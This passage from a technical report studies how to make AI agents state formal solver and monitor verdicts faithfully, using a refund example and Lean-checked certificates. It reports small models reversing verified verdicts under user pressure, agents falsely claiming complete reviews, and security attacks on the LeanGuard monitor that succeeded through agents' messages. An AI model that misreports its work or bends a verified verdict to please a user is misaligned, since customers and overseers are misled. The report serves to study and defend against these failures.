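A model can repeat the verdict correctly and then contradict it, as in "The solver returned unsatisfiable, so your refund can go ahead." A customer who doesn't know what "unsatisfiable" means will believe that the refund can go ahead.

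Huang and Deng compare three programs that could test the answer before the user reads it. They call these programs monitors, but we call them checks to avoid confusion with the formal monitor that blocks actions.

- The verdict check compares the restated verdict with the solver's verdict.
- The consistency check compares the conclusion with the one that follows from the restated verdict.
- The conclusion check compares the conclusion with ρ(v).

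Suppose the solver returned "unsatisfiable", so the refund is blocked. The checks treat the four possible answers as follows:

| Model's answer | Verdict check | Consistency check | Conclusion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so blocked" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Unsatisfiable, so allowed" | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Satisfiable, so allowed" | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
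| "Satisfiable, so blocked" | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The proof that the verdict check must miss some wrong answers is short:

1. The verdict check reads only the solver's verdict and the restated verdict.
2. For "Unsatisfiable, so blocked", both are "unsatisfiable". For "Unsatisfiable, so allowed", both are "unsatisfiable" too.
3. The check therefore gets the same input for both answers and has to treat them the same way.
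4. It must either accept the wrong answer or reject the right one.

The consistency check has a similar weakness. It doesn't read the solver's verdict, so it can't distinguish "Satisfiable, so allowed" from a correct answer about some other refund.

Running both checks would catch both wrong answers, because a conclusion that follows from a correct verdict is correct. But running both already amounts to computing ρ(v).

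The status line described in section 7 has the same weakness as the verdict check. Sethi and colleagues point out that a developer can find "retrieval_status: FAILED" with a text search. But the model writes that line, so it is a restated verdict. If an answer reported a failure in the status line and then presented an invented value, the search would find the status line but miss the invented value.

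### Catching the wrong conclusion means knowing the right one

Suppose a company has a check that accepts every correct conclusion and rejects every wrong one. A program could run the check on the solver's verdict with the conclusion "allowed", then with "blocked", and print the one conclusion the check accepts. Conversely, a program that computes the correct conclusion can check the model's conclusion by comparing the two.

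The company therefore gains nothing by having the model write the conclusion and then checking it. Huang and Deng recommend that the program print ρ(v) directly. They also see little use in having a person review a verdict that a checker has already confirmed, and suggest spending that time on the formalization instead.

That advice fits because the guarantee depends mainly on the formula matching the question. If the formula contained the mistyped limit from section 1, the program would print "allowed" for every unapproved refund of 180 dollars to card A.

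The program also has to control everything the user might take as the conclusion. In Huang and Deng's experiments, each answer ended with one line for the verdict and one for the conclusion, so a program could easily read or replace them. A chat message has no such lines, so the program could print "Blocked" and the model could still write "your refund is on its way" underneath, giving the customer two contradictory answers.

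### Results for five small models

Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They used random formulas with 8 or 10 variables, few enough for a program to confirm each "unsatisfiable" verdict by trying every assignment.

With neutral prompts, narration was almost perfect. Four models always reported the right conclusion, and Llama-3.1-8B got 4 of 240 wrong.

In another test, the user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand and asked the model to check again. Each model had 40 trials.

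| Model | Contradicted the verified verdict |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Did not finish |

DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the formulas itself instead of reporting the verdict it was given, and ran out of time. A system that printed the checker's verdict would have been right in every trial, but this follows from the design and is not an experimental finding.

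A customer who is sure her refund is within the rules would put the same kind of pressure on a refund agent. Third-party text in the model's context could also reverse the reported conclusion. Warnings in the prompt made this less common but did not stop it.

Frontier models may be better at repeating a verdict, though Huang and Deng did not test this. But capable models still write reports that don't match the record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The agents were describing their own work, not a solver's verdict, so these figures don't estimate how often they would misreport a verdict.

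### From the verdict to the reasons

The theorem covers only the yes-or-no verdict, so even the false 30-day answer from section 1 counts as a faithful narration. The verdict alone can't show which rules the refund broke.

If the certificate lists every violation, a program can also compute the broken rules, the cards and the amounts from it. As with the conclusion, a program with enough information to check these items can print them. A single solver proof may leave out a broken rule, so the program should use the full set of reasons from section 5.

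The argument doesn't extend to free prose. A certificate doesn't determine how to apologize, what to emphasize or how to offer help, so there is no single correct text to print.

This suggests a design that goes further than Huang and Deng's. A program prints the verdict, the rule numbers, the facts and the correction set, and the model writes only the prose that connects them to the conversation. It is a proposal, and none of the studies described here tested it as a whole. For the refund, the customer would read:

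> This refund is blocked under two rules. **Rule 1** requires refunds to go to the card that paid for the order. Card A paid, and this refund would go to card B. **Rule 2** requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100 dollars. This refund is for 180 dollars, and we have no approval on record for this order. The refund can go through if you switch it to card A and get a manager's approval within the next 18 days. I'm sorry about the delay. Would you like me to ask a manager to approve a refund to card A?

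The model writes only the last paragraph. The program adds the rest after the model has finished, so the model can't change it.

Even two friendly sentences can contain a false claim. "Delay" implies that the refund is still possible, which would be wrong for an order that is 45 days old. The offer to ask a manager is false if the agent can't ask one. A developer could have the model choose from a few approved sentences, each with a condition for its use, or could reject any model-written prose that mentions an amount, a card or an outcome. The developer could also run the round-trip check from section 9 on the model's paragraph, which is much shorter than a full explanation.

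### Tests of parts of the design

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal monitor written in Lean. When the monitor blocks a tool call, it returns a record of the failed rules and the evidence, along with a separate prose hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The Lean policy determines the record, but nothing verifies the hint.

A test on τ²-bench with five Qwen models compared the record and hint with a message stating only that the call did not run. The record and hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents went on to meet the missing requirement and complete the action in 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Only agents read the record, so the test doesn't show whether customers would understand it.

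Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for repairs, which are changes to a blocked call that would make the policy allow it. Of the 252 denials caused by the values in a call, Lean found a repair for 88 and proved that the policy allowed each repaired call. The search typically took 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the repair sent a refund to the order's original payment method, which is the correction for rule 1. The search ran after the conversations ended, so the agents never received the repairs.

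A repair is narrower than a correction set because it can change only the call. For the 180-dollar refund, switching to card A is not enough, and the manager's approval is not part of the call. The search could find a 100-dollar refund to card A, but the developer would have to exclude that repair if the customer wants the full amount. The search would then find nothing, although the customer could still get the full refund with the manager's approval. The program should therefore print corrections computed from all the facts. Printing them is also safer than having the model phrase them, since the small models in section 5 often failed to turn a correct change into usable advice.

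Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, tested a looser arrangement in which the model writes sentences with references to data fields, such as "{paying card} paid for the order", and a program fills in the values. In 20 summaries of basketball games, at least 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field. Linking the text to the data also cut the average time people needed to verify the text by about 20%.

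In this arrangement, the program guarantees that the value is correct, but not that the sentence around it is true. If the model wrote "{receiving card} paid for the order", the program would print "Card B paid for the order", which is false. The model can also write sentences without references, so it could still add the 30-day rule. It is safer for the program to give the reasons for a block in whole sentences printed from the templates in section 6.

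Text from a program can also mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its tools worked correctly, but their output omitted details such as limits on the search or on the number of results, and an agent gave users wrong or incomplete information. In one test, verifiers accepted wrong answers in all 90 cases when the output omitted such details and rejected them in all 90 when it included them. The refund text already limits its claim to approvals on record, but if the program searched only the past week's records, it should print that too.

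Having a program state the verdict does not protect the rest of the conversation. In security tests of LeanGuard, 289 attacks succeeded even though the monitor had allowed no calls that changed anything. Sankar and colleagues found the harm in the agents' messages, which included wrong bill amounts and false claims about policy.

### Action certificates in Lean

The design above explains blocked actions. For actions that go ahead, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes certificates that Lean can check. The language model proposes an action, and a small program decides whether to run it. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old drafts.

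| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Delete the file "old_meeting.md" |
| State before and after | The user's files, with and without this one |
| Precondition | The file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in a permitted folder |
| Postcondition | This file is gone and nothing else has changed |
| Proofs | Both conditions hold, and running the action leads from the first state to the second |

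For a series of actions, each certificate must start from the state in which the previous one ended.

The agent also tries to delete a design document that belongs to the team. There is no proof that the document belongs to the user, so Lean rejects the certificate and the program blocks the deletion. A blocked action therefore has no valid certificate on which to base an explanation. LeanGuard's denials are a better basis for explanations, because Lean checked each of the 1,613 policy denials as a theorem when the researchers replayed the conversations.

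Koomullil relies on a log instead. In a test with a small file system, the log entries for all 13 blocks included the failed condition, the value that broke it and the expected value. A program could print a reason from these entries, but a log entry is not a proof, so the reader has to trust the code that wrote it.

If Lean accepts a certificate, the action met the stated conditions in the formal model of the system. The proofs for these certificates use no axioms, so they contain no hidden unproved assumptions. The company still has to trust that the conditions express the right policy, that the formal model matches the actual files, and that Lean's kernel is correct.

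The same test shows how much depends on the conditions. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions. The system blocked 12, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden text patterns. The six that the system allowed broke none of the conditions for their tasks. Five were deletions within the limit of five deletions per task, and one moved a recent file in a task that had no age condition for moves. Even a faithful explanation of why the system allowed these actions would not have helped the user.

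Koomullil also proposes attaching a summary, called an assurance card, to each response. The card gives an overall verdict, such as "certified" or "abstain", and a consistency test compares that verdict with some of the card's other fields. Like the consistency check above, this test would accept a card whose verdict and fields were wrong in the same way. The card therefore includes a digital fingerprint of the underlying certificates, so an auditor can check them directly. Koomullil has written the card's definition but not yet compiled it in Lean.

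Lean typically takes less than a tenth of a second to recheck a certificate. Koomullil estimates that producing the most demanding combinations of certificates could cost 5 to 20 times as much as an ordinary response, but that action certificates add almost nothing to the cost.

### The cost in readability

Printed reasons can be tedious to read. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that templates based only on the data's format tend to produce formulaic text. With examples in the prompt, their own method's biographies of invented people scored about as well as ordinary model text, or better, on similarity to human-written versions. Its summaries of basketball games, which draw on far more data, generally scored worse. A blocked refund involves only a few facts, so it is closer to the biographies, but the company ownership chains in section 6 would probably be harder to present this way.

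An auditor can use a rule identifier such as LeanGuard's "retail.payment" to find the rule, but a customer can't and would find it distracting. The program could print the identifier only in the auditor's copy and give the customer the sentence from the policy.

A customer may also skip the printed reasons and read only the model's friendlier paragraph. In the planning study in section 5, people found model-written answers more helpful than template answers. Putting the verdict first and keeping the model's paragraph short would make the printed part harder to miss.

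A purely printed explanation is weakest at handling follow-up questions. A program can answer questions about changes to the refund by running the monitor again, as in section 8. But if the customer asks why the shop requires approval above 100 dollars, the certificate doesn't contain the reason. Unless the shop has written an answer for the program to print, the model should tell her that it doesn't have that information.
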